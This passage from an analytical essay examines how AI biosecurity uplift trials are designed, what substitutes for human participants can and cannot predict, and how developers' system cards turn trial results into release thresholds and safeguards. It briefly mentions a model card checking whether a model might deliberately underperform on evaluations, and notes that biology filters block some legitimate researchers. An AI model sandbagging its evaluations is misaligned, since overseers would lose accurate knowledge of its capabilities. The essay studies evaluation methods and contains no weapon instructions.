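Medical researchers have more experience with such designs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes umbrella trials, which test several products at once for one disease, from platform trials, which continue indefinitely while products enter and leave. The three-model example resembles an umbrella trial. Righetti suggests that if policymakers ever needed constant evidence, researchers could run a "continuous" trial and recruit new participants as new models came out. That would be a kind of platform trial.

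A platform trial costs more to set up than an ordinary trial, but adding a treatment to it is cheaper than starting a new trial. Park, Sharif and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Evaluation of Cost and Time Required for a Platform Trial*, surveyed 16 experts and simulated tests of ten treatments, based on a long-running British prostate cancer trial. Setting up the platform took about 16 months and $2.2 million, compared with 8 months and $1.1 million for an ordinary trial with two groups. Adding a treatment later took three months and about $76,000. Ten separate trials cost 57.5% more than the platform.

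Uplift trials might save less. Adding a model might be quicker than adding a drug, but a three-month delay would use up half the time between Righetti's proposed trials. The medical evidence for the claimed savings also comes largely from simulations, according to McLennan, Griessbach and colleagues (2026) in *Barriers and Facilitators of Platform Trials*. They surveyed 40 people who had worked on platform trials and found no consensus on whether these cost less than ordinary trials. Of the 37 who answered a question about planning, 33 said platform trials took longer to plan.

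Respondents also described problems that Righetti's dedicated teams might face. Funders usually pay for projects with an end date, and staff get no break when new treatments keep arriving. One respondent said that study nurses were "exhausted and glad when the trial finally stopped". But some valued how a permanent team keeps its knowledge instead of dispersing after each study.

A continuous trial needs fewer control participants than separate trials only if the periods in which the models are tested overlap. For a trial of two treatments with a fixed total number of participants, Bofill Roig and colleagues show that a shared control group has no advantage if the second treatment is added after half of the participants have joined. If researchers compare each treatment only with controls recruited over the same period, the best design is then two trials, one after the other. In the laboratory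 trial, Hong and colleagues assigned all 153 people at once, so they could not have given a later model its own randomly assigned group. A continuous trial would have to recruit new participants regularly, perhaps every month, and divide each intake between ordinary search and the latest models.

Testing too many models at once would delay the result for each. Freitag, Zocholl and colleagues found this problem with drugs in *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder*, although they also expect a platform trial's larger network of sites to recruit faster. Suppose a laboratory can recruit 40 new people a month. With one model and a control group, it would fill two groups of 75 in just under four months. With three models and a control group, it would need seven and a half months, and developers might have replaced all three models by then.

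### Reusing old control groups

Researchers could save more by comparing people who use a new model with the control group from an earlier trial. Statisticians call such controls non-concurrent. Researchers are most tempted to use them late in a platform trial, when many earlier control participants are available.

The danger is that something other than the treatment has changed. *Developing generic templates to shape the future*, a paper on platform trials, lists the patients, the disease, the standard of care and the way researchers assess outcomes as examples. Most of these have a counterpart in uplift trials. New participants may have learned more biology from chatbots, or had less practice finding information without them. Search engines and laboratory software, which make up the "standard of care" for a novice, keep gaining AI features. Researchers can block the features they know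 about, but they cannot give new participants the internet as it was in 2025.

Criteria for success can change too. After the laboratory trial ended, but before they knew which participants were in which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original amount. If a later team used the original threshold for its AI group and the published 2025 results for its control group, it would underestimate the uplift.

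Suppose 12 of 76 people (15.8%) succeed with a new model in a later trial. In the 2025 control group, 5 of 76 people (6.6%) succeeded, so the uplift appears to be about 9 percentage points. But if ordinary tools had improved so much that 12 of the 76 new participants would have succeeded without the model, the true uplift would be zero. If people had instead become worse at working without AI, a comparison with the old control group would understate how much the model helps them.

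*On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel et al., 2023) reviews 43 articles on statistical methods for this problem. One method, "test-then-pool", combines old and new controls unless a statistical test finds a difference between them. This is risky in small trials. If the later team recruited its own control group of 76 and 12 succeeded, the usual test would not find a significant difference from the old group's 5 of 76. The team would combine the groups, get a control success rate of 11.2%, and report a false uplift of nearly 5 percentage points.

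Most of the articles instead give old controls less weight than new ones. Others use regression to adjust for changes over time. Regression gives unbiased results if time affects every group equally, but that is doubtful in an uplift trial, because people's growing skill with chatbots mainly helps the group that has one.

Drug regulators are cautious about old controls. In the same review, 30 of 37 regulatory guidelines raised the concern that old and new patients might not be comparable, while 12 accepted such controls for rare diseases. During the pandemic, the FDA advised companies to compare COVID-19 treatments with controls randomized over the same period, according to FDAnews' *COVID-19 Master Protocol Trial Participants Should Be Randomized, FDA Says*. Cytel's *The FDA Revises Master Protocol Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency issued a revised draft of its general guidance in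 June 2026, with more detail on shared controls.

For trials with novices, reusing control data from earlier trials doesn't seem worth the savings. At a hypothetical cost of $4,000 per person, leaving out a control group of 75 would save $0.3 million of $1.9 million, but it would lose the randomized comparison that makes the trial worth running. Reusing controls makes more sense when few people are willing to work without AI, as METR found with software developers.

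### Comparing uplift across years

Results from repeated trials can be hard to compare even when each trial has a new control group. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with ordinary tools in the first year and 15% with the newest model. By the second year, ordinary tools have gained that model's abilities, so 15% succeed without the newest model and 20% with it. In the third year, the figures are 20% and 25%. The measured uplift is 5 points every year, even though the share of novices who succeed with the newest model has risen from 15% to 25%. By the third year, more novices succeed with ordinary tools alone than succeeded with the newest model in the first.

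Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish the control group, used to measure an effect within one trial, from the baseline, a reference point for comparing effects across trials. Researchers could reveal the change in this example by publishing each group's success rate along with the uplift, provided the participants and tasks had stayed similar. They could also add a reference group that uses the same older model in every trial. A group of 75 would cost another $0.3 million at the invented price, and the developer would have to keep the model snapshot available for years.

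Without a permanent reference group, each trial could include the main model from the previous trial, and researchers could add up the improvements, but the uncertainty would accumulate too. If the comparisons are independent and equally precise, the total across four of them has twice the margin of error of a single comparison.

Small trials also make it hard to detect a change in uplift. In the laboratory trial, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points below the control group's. If a repeat of the same size found an uplift of 15 points, with the control group again at 6.6%, the estimated change would be about 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 30, and researchers could be fairly confident that uplift had grown. If the repeat found an uplift of 7 points, the interval for the change would run from about −4 to 21. Because that range includes zero, they could not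 tell whether uplift had changed.

Active Site describes its 2025 trial as a baseline, says it is committed to repeating the work, and may already be doing so. MATS's *Active Site*, an outline of research projects for a fellowship programme, mentions "a new 2026 novice uplift study" that should produce chat logs, weekly notebook entries, surveys and results for each task. The outline gives no results and does not say how many people took part or which models they used. Active Site hopes to combine the data with earlier studies to estimate how participants would have done with other models, and to check the estimates against real results that it has set aside.

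Repeating the 2025 tasks exactly would make comparison easiest, but this is no longer possible for the cloning task. Rodriguez and colleagues published which DNA fragments were correct when they explained why participants failed. Participants in a new trial could look up the answer, and it may be in future models' training data. Researchers can replace the fragments, but they would then need to check that the new puzzle is as hard as the old one, for example by giving both versions to people who have neither AI nor the internet.

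## Tests that replace human participants

Evaluators would not need to recruit people for every new model if a cheaper test could reliably predict the result of an uplift trial. Tests without people can also be fast. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October, received preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, and released the model on 17 November. An eight-week laboratory trial could not have been finished in that time.

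Evaluators have three main substitutes for human participants:

| Substitute | What goes in | What evaluators score | What must hold for it to predict uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | A task, and a language model that plays the user | The simulated user's final answer | The simulator makes the same mistakes as real people, about as often |
| Transcript replay | Questions that people asked in an earlier trial | A newer model's replies | People would still ask those questions, and would act on better replies |
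| Agent tests | A whole task, with data and tools | How much of the task the agent completes | The test resembles the real work, and users can hand that work over |

All three can estimate only how people would do with AI. Uplift also depends on how they would do without it, and a simulated control group is hard to build. A language model that plays a novice with a search engine has already learned a lot of biology in training, and telling it to act ignorant does not remove that knowledge. Evaluators would probably have to reuse the control group's results from an earlier trial, and these may be out of date.

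### Simulated users

The evaluator gives a language model a task and a description of a person to imitate. This simulated user writes a message to the model under test, receives a reply, and then either writes another message or gives a final answer. Evaluators can run thousands of these conversations in a day and repeat them for each new model.

Chang and colleagues built a user simulator from their ChatBench data. It writes a first message based on the benchmark question, and after each reply it either continues the conversation or answers the question. They trained it on some of the real conversations and used it to predict how accurately people would answer other questions with AI. Training raised the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy by more than 0.2.

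That is an improvement, but a high correlation across questions does not guarantee an accurate estimate of uplift. A simulator that scored exactly 20 points too high on every question would correlate perfectly with real users and still overstate the uplift by 20 points. The simulator's task was also easier than it would be in a safety evaluation, where it would need to predict how people use a model that nobody has yet tested with people.

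The medical trial in the UK shows how badly an untrained simulator can predict human results. Bean and colleagues told language models to play the patients, using everyday language and short messages. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with less than 34.5% for real participants using the same models and at most about 48% for the control group. An evaluator who compared the simulated patients with the control group would have reported that AI improved results by about 13 percentage points, when it made real participants' results worse by about as much.

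One likely reason is that a simulated patient can repeat any symptom exactly from the full written scenario it is given. Real participants were given the scenario too, but often left out details. Instructing the simulator to write like a layperson changes its vocabulary but may not change which details it leaves out.

Two studies from 2026 found similar problems with τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* compared the simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. With simulated customers, agents also scored too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones, so evaluators could not correct the scores by adjusting them by a fixed amount.

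*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran τ-bench with 451 people and compared their behaviour with that of 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed the vagueness or frustration of real customers, which made the agents' tasks easier. More capable models were not always better at imitating people. Better models alone may therefore not fix the problem, and simulators may need new training data from human trials as people's habits change.

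Laboratory work is also hard to simulate because a simulated novice has no dish of cells to look at, so it must invent what it sees or the evaluator must describe it. If the evaluator writes that the liquid has turned cloudy, the simulated novice doesn't have to notice the change. Simulated users are better suited to tasks that people do entirely by text, such as planning an experiment.

### Replaying old questions to new models

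In transcript replay, researchers take the messages participants wrote in an earlier trial, send them to a newer model, and compare its replies with those the participants received. They need only the old transcripts and a way to tell good advice from bad, not new participants.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models gave better advice on which DNA fragments to choose in the cloning task. This step suits this kind of comparison because each choice is clearly right or wrong. Few steps in laboratory work have such a clear answer. For an open question, such as why some cells are growing slowly, an expert would have to judge every reply.

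Replay works best for the first message in a conversation. Suppose a participant asked which fragment to use, the old model recommended the wrong one, and the participant then asked how to cut it. If the new model recommends a different fragment, the second question no longer makes sense. Researchers can leave the old model's reply in the conversation and see whether the new model points out the mistake. This is useful, but it tests how well the new model corrects bad advice that it might never have given. Researchers could also have a simulated user write the rest of the conversation, but that requires a good simulator.

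Even perfect information about the replies would not show how people would use them. Suppose a newer model raises the share of correct advice on a choice from 40% to 90%. If people always followed the advice, correct choices would rise by 50 points. If they followed it half the time and chose correctly 30% of the time when they didn't, correct choices would rise from 35% to 60%. If 41% of people with a workable plan then succeeded at the bench, as in the cloning task, success would rise by about 10 points, from 14.4% to 24.6%.

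The old questions also reflect the novices who asked them in 2025, who had less practice with chatbots than novices have now. Many in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image. Replay can't show how a newer model would have interpreted photographs that participants never took, so it may underestimate a model that has improved mainly at reading images, or one that prompts users to send them.

Replay gives stronger evidence when the new model does badly. If the model still gives wrong answers to most of the questions that novices asked about a step, it is unlikely to help many novices with that step. Good answers make a larger uplift more plausible and give researchers a good reason to run another trial.

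### Agents working without a user

Agent tests involve no human user. OpenAI introduced one such test, BioBasicsBench, in November 2026 in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. It gives an agent raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI argues that existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, so they may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, in which experiments fail and observations conflict.

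*AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, reports that OpenAI took the tasks from real experiments with the enzyme-design company Ligo. The agent receives material such as photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings, and must interpret the data, find errors, and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

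A single average score does not separate errors that would matter to a beginner from those that often would not. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly told two patterns of DNA bands apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. A beginner might never notice that mistake. In another task, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, ending up about 12% above the reference count, which would often do little harm.

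BioBasicsBench comes closer to a novice's needs than a written quiz does, because a novice might ask an AI to interpret a confusing image. But the agent starts with evidence that someone competent has already collected. A novice would first have to run the experiment, take a usable photograph, and realize it was worth sending. The score is therefore a better estimate of how a model would help a trained technician than of how it would help a beginner.

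Sequitur Research's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra covers a much longer piece of work, one that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a two-stage check of its results. It had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once a run had started.

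The evaluation aims to measure how much of this workflow the model can do on its own. Predicting uplift from the result requires two more assumptions. The first is that the user has a laboratory like the simulated one, which is advanced and well funded, with resources the model can call on. A novice is unlikely to have one. The second is that the simulated samples and instruments fail in the same ways as real ones. OpenAI describes the evaluation as exploratory and says it has not yet decided what result would indicate a worrying uplift.

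The second assumption is doubtful. *AI Scientists' Last Exam* (AISLE), a benchmark that DeepTech also describes, tested models both in simulation and with real automated equipment. The models proposed recipes for solutions with a given colour or acidity, machines mixed the solutions, and the models used the measurements to choose the next recipe. Seven models ran 4,079 real experiments in total. GPT 5.5 scored 90.74 at finding recipes in simulation but 16.46 with real equipment. On the hardest recipes, with eight ingredients, none of 54 real runs met the strict target.

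The AISLE team also made the equipment dispense slightly wrong volumes partway through some runs, without telling the models. The models got back to the target in 12 of 20 such runs. Gemini had been the best at finding recipes but did not recover in any of its three runs. In one run, Claude noticed that an old recipe now gave a different result, but it kept combining data from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Mixing coloured liquids is very different from editing DNA, so the size of the drop may not apply to Sequitur's simulation. Even so, evaluators have good reason to check any simulated result against at least a few real experiments.

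### How to validate a substitute

A substitute for human participants needs to predict the uplift that a trial would measure, which it may be able to do without imitating every detail of human behaviour. Researchers can check its accuracy only by making predictions and then running trials.

A single successful prediction is weak evidence that a substitute is accurate. Suppose a substitute predicts an uplift of 10 percentage points, and in a trial with 75 people per group, 16 succeed with AI and 9 without it. The measured uplift is about 9 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 21, so predictions of 0 or 20 points would also have been consistent with the trial.

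Researchers can learn more by testing whether a substitute for human participants correctly predicts which of two models helps people more. A coin flip would be right half the time in one comparison, but right in all five of five independent comparisons only about 3% of the time. If researchers ran two trials a year with three models each, they would get six estimates of uplift, though estimates that share a control group would not be fully independent.

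A substitute for human participants can easily seem to predict uplift across models released years apart. Newer models tend to score higher and may also give more uplift, so almost any score that rises over time would seem to predict it, even a score on a test unrelated to the task. Predicting differences between models released in the same month, or which tasks a model will fail to help with, is much harder. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, a good substitute would have predicted that AI would help novices with DNA fragment design but make no clear difference on the 13-hour virology exercise.

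Researchers should also record their predictions before seeing the trial's results, since they could otherwise adjust the simulator's instructions until its output matched those results. Active Site plans to follow the same principle by checking its estimates against results it has set aside. Holding back a few questions or participants from one trial is a start, but if evaluators want to use a substitute on next year's models, they should test it on models it has never been fitted to.

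Drug researchers have had the same problem when they measured a quick outcome instead of the one that matters to patients. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. Patients on two of these drugs died at a higher rate than those on a placebo. Irregular heartbeats predicted deaths among untreated patients, but suppressing the heartbeats with those drugs did not prevent deaths. Similarly, people who get better answers from a chatbot may do better work, but an update that improves the answers may not improve the work as much.

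No substitute for human participants has yet passed a test across several models and trials. Until one does, substitutes are most useful for choosing which models and tasks to test with people and for finding problems in a trial's design before anyone recruits participants.

### If the model does better alone

A more radical view is that human trials are the poor substitute. On the molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, anyone who had copied the best standalone model's answers would have scored almost twice as high as the novices with AI. For a safety evaluation, the model's own score seems more relevant, because a person who wants to cause harm can let the model do the work.

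This argument is stronger for agents. In the hypothetical example earlier, a person took part in every step, from describing the problem to following the advice. An agent that plans the work, runs the software and corrects its own errors needs a person only at the start. In one of SecureBio's tests, agents had to reproduce published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers alone. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, exceeding the published results in some cases. If novices attempted the same tasks through a chat window, the trial would mostly measure how much their involvement reduced the model's performance.

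On this view, uplift trials are slow and measure the wrong thing. Their results depend on how well a few dozen people used AI in a particular year, and people can learn to use it better, or let it do more of the work, without any change in the model. If models keep improving, the gap between assisted novices and models working alone may also grow, as it did across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

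The argument is convincing for work that people can do entirely on a computer and hand over to the model in full. On this work, someone who knows when to rely on the model can do at least as well as the model alone, so a trial with unskilled users can seriously understate the risk. The argument is less convincing for other kinds of work.

Much dangerous work is physical. An agent can write a laboratory plan, but someone has to carry it out, and most novices with a workable plan for the cloning task still failed in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less with laboratory work. A standalone model's score on planning tasks is weak evidence about the physical part of the work.

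Automation weakens this reply but does not defeat it. According to DeepTech, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the model designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and the equipment tested them. The cost of the protein fell by about 40% compared with the best earlier result. Experts can also carry out a model's plans. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. Yet novices in the laboratory trial, who had mostly older models, got no measurable help with cloning. How much a model contributes depends heavily on who or what carries out its plans, so the right test depends on whether the people of concern could use skilled staff or automated equipment.

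People also supply goals and judgement. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. When the scientists were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. Two of the three researchers work at OpenAI and the other is a paid contractor there. The study describes what scientists chose to do, so it doesn't prove that an agent would have failed without them.

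*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) provides better evidence that agents still need human judgement. The benchmark comes from the company Gamow Labs and is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench. Its 20 tasks are drawn from real laboratory records. In each task, the agent receives everything the laboratory knew at some point in a project and must decide what to do next. Biologists checked the tasks, and evaluators mark each decision against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory did. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

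The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given one-sentence hints, they often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. A person who can give such a hint could get much more from the agent than its standalone score suggests. Experts are more likely than novices to know which hint to give, so agent tests may underestimate how much AI helps experts in particular. However, the laboratory's own decision was not necessarily the best one, and each agent tried each task only once.

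OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports a similar finding about dangerous ideas. Two experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialized knowledge. Turner quotes them as saying that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. This was a small pilot, and it tested what the model offers someone with few ideas of their own. It provides much less evidence about how much the model would help someone who already has a specific plan.

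Another reply is that governments and companies need to know how AI is affecting people now, regardless of what an agent could achieve alone. A health regulator who relied on the models' standalone scores in the medical trial would have approved a product that made its users worse at identifying what was wrong with them. Standalone tests cannot detect such harmful effects, because they occur only when people are involved. The slowdown in METR's first trial with developers is another example.

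These replies do not justify repeating the 2025 trials unchanged. If people increasingly delegate work to agents, a trial that gives them only a chatbot will be out of date, however well researchers run it. A better trial would compare four conditions: people with ordinary tools, people with a chatbot, people supervising an agent, and the agent alone, which requires no recruits. For laboratory work, a trained technician could follow the agent's instructions exactly as written, so that a beginner's lack of manual skill would not be mistaken for a flaw in the plan.

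Suppose 10% of people succeed with ordinary tools and the agent succeeds alone in 40% of attempts. If 38% of people with the agent succeed, the agent's own score is a good guide to what they can obtain. If 60% succeed, people are contributing something the agent lacks, and a standalone test would miss a third of the successes. If only 20% succeed, people are making the agent less effective, and the uplift could jump once they learn to let it work on its own. If several such trials found that people with agents and agents alone did about equally well on a type of task, evaluators could reasonably stop recruiting people for it and test only the agent.

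## How uplift results enter release decisions

To decide whether a model's measured uplift is too large, AI developers set thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which they will add safeguards or hold the model back. A trial of a few dozen people at one point in time can only partly show whether a model is below a threshold and whether it will stay there as people learn to use it.

A hypothetical company has promised extra safeguards if its model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous project by 10 percentage points or more. Its trial finds an uplift of 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 8, which is entirely below the threshold. But the company expects users to gain another 3 points with practice, and it allows 2 more for methods the trial didn't cover. With these added to the top of the interval, the total is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 points, so the company adds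 the safeguards. This may be overcautious, since the true effect is probably not at the top of the interval. But the company would have released the model without the extra safeguards if it had considered only the trial's interval.

### Early trials by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published one of the first uplift trials by a developer in January 2024. The trial recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with those who had only the internet. Participants worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat, and graders scored their work on a ten-point scale. With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, and completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. These differences were not statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most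 a mild uplift.

The trial was too small to firmly support that conclusion. With 25 experts per group and a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented but plausible figure), the confidence interval for the experts' gain in accuracy would run from about −0.2 to 2.0 points. It was also unclear how large a gain would be dangerous.

Anthropic used explicit cut-offs when it tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten evaluations that Anthropic reported for the model, including a trial on acquiring bioweapons. It lists no biological or chemical evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. In the trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write an acquisition plan. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5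 times as much.

Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger. It released the model with stricter protections, including filters against dangerous requests and better security for the weights. The caution was reasonable because, with groups this small, the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

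Later that year, Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4.5 helped people with a harder task, writing a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The ten people with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the 11 with only the internet.

### The expert trial for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated this task in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the general public. The participants were PhD-level biologists without expertise in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol, which graders marked against a 96-point rubric. The rubric included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

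| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures | Days available |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 | 4 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 3 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 | |

People with Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for a control group of six people with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable only if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the possible 18. They averaged 4.3, so the result was well outside that threshold.

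The cut-off concerns the quality of the protocols rather than the size of the uplift because even a tenfold increase in the chance of a flawless protocol can leave that chance small. If critical failures occurred independently and at random, protocols averaging 6.6 critical failures would be flawless about 0.14% of the time. The chance would rise to 1.4% at an average of 4.3 and to 17% at 1.8. The real chance was probably lower, because the results varied less than this calculation assumes. The best protocol had two critical failures, and almost all the others had at least four.

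The uplift ratio alone would have been misleading. It was about 1.7 for Mythos Preview (0.64 ÷ 0.37), lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, although people with Mythos Preview made fewer critical mistakes. The two trials had different control groups, and the ratio depends as much on the control group's score as on the AI group's. The groups were also small enough for chance to matter. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had one day less to work or were less able.

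Anthropic combined the trial with other evidence about two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19, typically with new weapons.

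| Evidence | Cut-off | Result | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol trial | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average | 4.3 | No |
| Trial in which ten biologists planned a catastrophic scenario | One plan that graders consider both workable and substantially helped by the model | None | No |
| Experts' ratings of uplift, for CB-1 | Median of 2 out of 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Experts' ratings of uplift, for CB-2 | A third of the experts, and at least three, give a 4 | None did | No |
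| Virology questions | 22.1%, the experts' average | 57.4% | Yes |
| Two long virology tasks for agents | 80% | 81% and 94% | Yes |

The model reached the cut-offs on the automated tests but not in the trials with people. The expert ratings came from more than a dozen specialists, who explored with the model how someone might develop a weapon. Several said the model helped most in areas the user knew least about. One warned that it might seem this way partly because people cannot spot errors outside their own field.

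Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but applied safeguards for that level anyway. The company concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, mainly because its scientific judgement was weak. The model tended to choose overcomplicated methods, and it elaborated on users' unworkable ideas instead of challenging them.

Two features of the method affect how far a release decision can rely on the trials. The trials took so long that Anthropic had to run them on an earlier snapshot of the model, and it used automated benchmarks to argue that the final version had similar abilities. Anthropic also measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. This fixed baseline keeps gradual gains visible, but a control group recruited in 2026 can only approximate the conditions of 2023.

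### Safeguards without proof of uplift

Developers have also added safeguards without a trial showing that the model could help people cause harm. OpenAI applied its protections for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025. It defined that level as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm, and acknowledged in the agent's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

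Once a company has applied these safeguards, it matters less whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic makes this point in the Mythos Preview card and says it may then analyse the question in less detail. This is sensible if the safeguards work, but it weakens a company's reason to pay for trials with novices. The harder decisions now concern the higher threshold and more skilled users. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

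Precaution also restricts legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a model that can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. According to the company, the model could help someone develop a new treatment or give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere, and the two uses are often difficult to distinguish. A filter strict enough to stop most attackers will therefore block some medical researchers.

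### What the newest system cards report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released more capable models since October 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic offers its latest model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer.

The card for these models includes new exercises with experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from 16 participants who worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 who worked on one about rare earths. None of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13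 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

These figures are what graders and participants believed would have happened without AI, rather than results from a control group. Such beliefs can be wrong. In METR's first trial with software developers, the developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The increase from 8.4 to 15 days could also mean that the reports had become longer or more elaborate. Saving someone three weeks of work could add a great deal of danger, but only if the plan is workable, so the feasibility scores are the more important result.

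Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its decision. He doubts that this method will reveal a dangerous model in advance if each new model looks only slightly better than the last. The objection is fair, since the Mythos Preview card at least gave readers a limit of 1.8 critical failures to compare with the result of 4.3.

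OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The evaluations that Turner quotes from the model's system card mostly test it without a user. In Bio-Probe, for example, the model reads a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Seven academics supplied the 21 unpublished results that serve as answers. EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent new computational methods for biology, and Sequitur's test covers simulated laboratory work. Experts took part as red-teamers, but none of these evaluations compares how people perform with and without the model.

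OpenAI takes a similar approach with its specialized biology model. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological evaluations, ranging from questions about laboratory protocols to predictions of how proteins function. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 edition had already listed mainly question sets on virology, protocols and troubleshooting for OpenAI.

Google defines its threshold for weapons of mass destruction by uplift and calls it "Uplift Level 1". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has sections on assessing the model against Google's capability levels, additional static evaluations, independent external testing and whether the model might deliberately underperform. It has no separate section on trials with people, though the capability assessments could draw on such trials.

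### What a null result can justify

If a trial finds no significant uplift, a company might argue that it can relax its safeguards. How far the result supports this depends on what the trial could have detected. The eight-week laboratory trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely. Given a doubling, the trial would have produced a non-significant result 64% of the time. Given no effect, it would have done so about 95% of the time, assuming a 5% rate of false alarms. The probability of a doubling after the result is therefore

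0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

The person should become a little less worried, but hardly enough to remove a safeguard. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so by the same calculation the probability of a tripling would fall from 50% to about 22%.

The calculation also applies only to the route and the people tested in the trial, and trained biologists might succeed where novices failed. Anthropic's trials with experts partly address this limitation, but they end with a written plan. Anthropic says even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out, and it is supporting longer studies of practical laboratory skill.

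A null result from a well-designed trial should be able to change a release decision. If a company treats every positive result as a reason for more safeguards and every null result as inconclusive, its trials can't help it decide when to relax safeguards. The company could avoid this by stating before the trial which result would lead it to relax a particular restriction, such as a filter that blocks many legitimate biologists.

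### Whether safeguards should wait

Righetti, who proposed running trials twice a year, argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. A trial takes time, and so does building and testing a filter. A company that did one after the other would have to delay the model's release or leave the model unprotected until both were finished.

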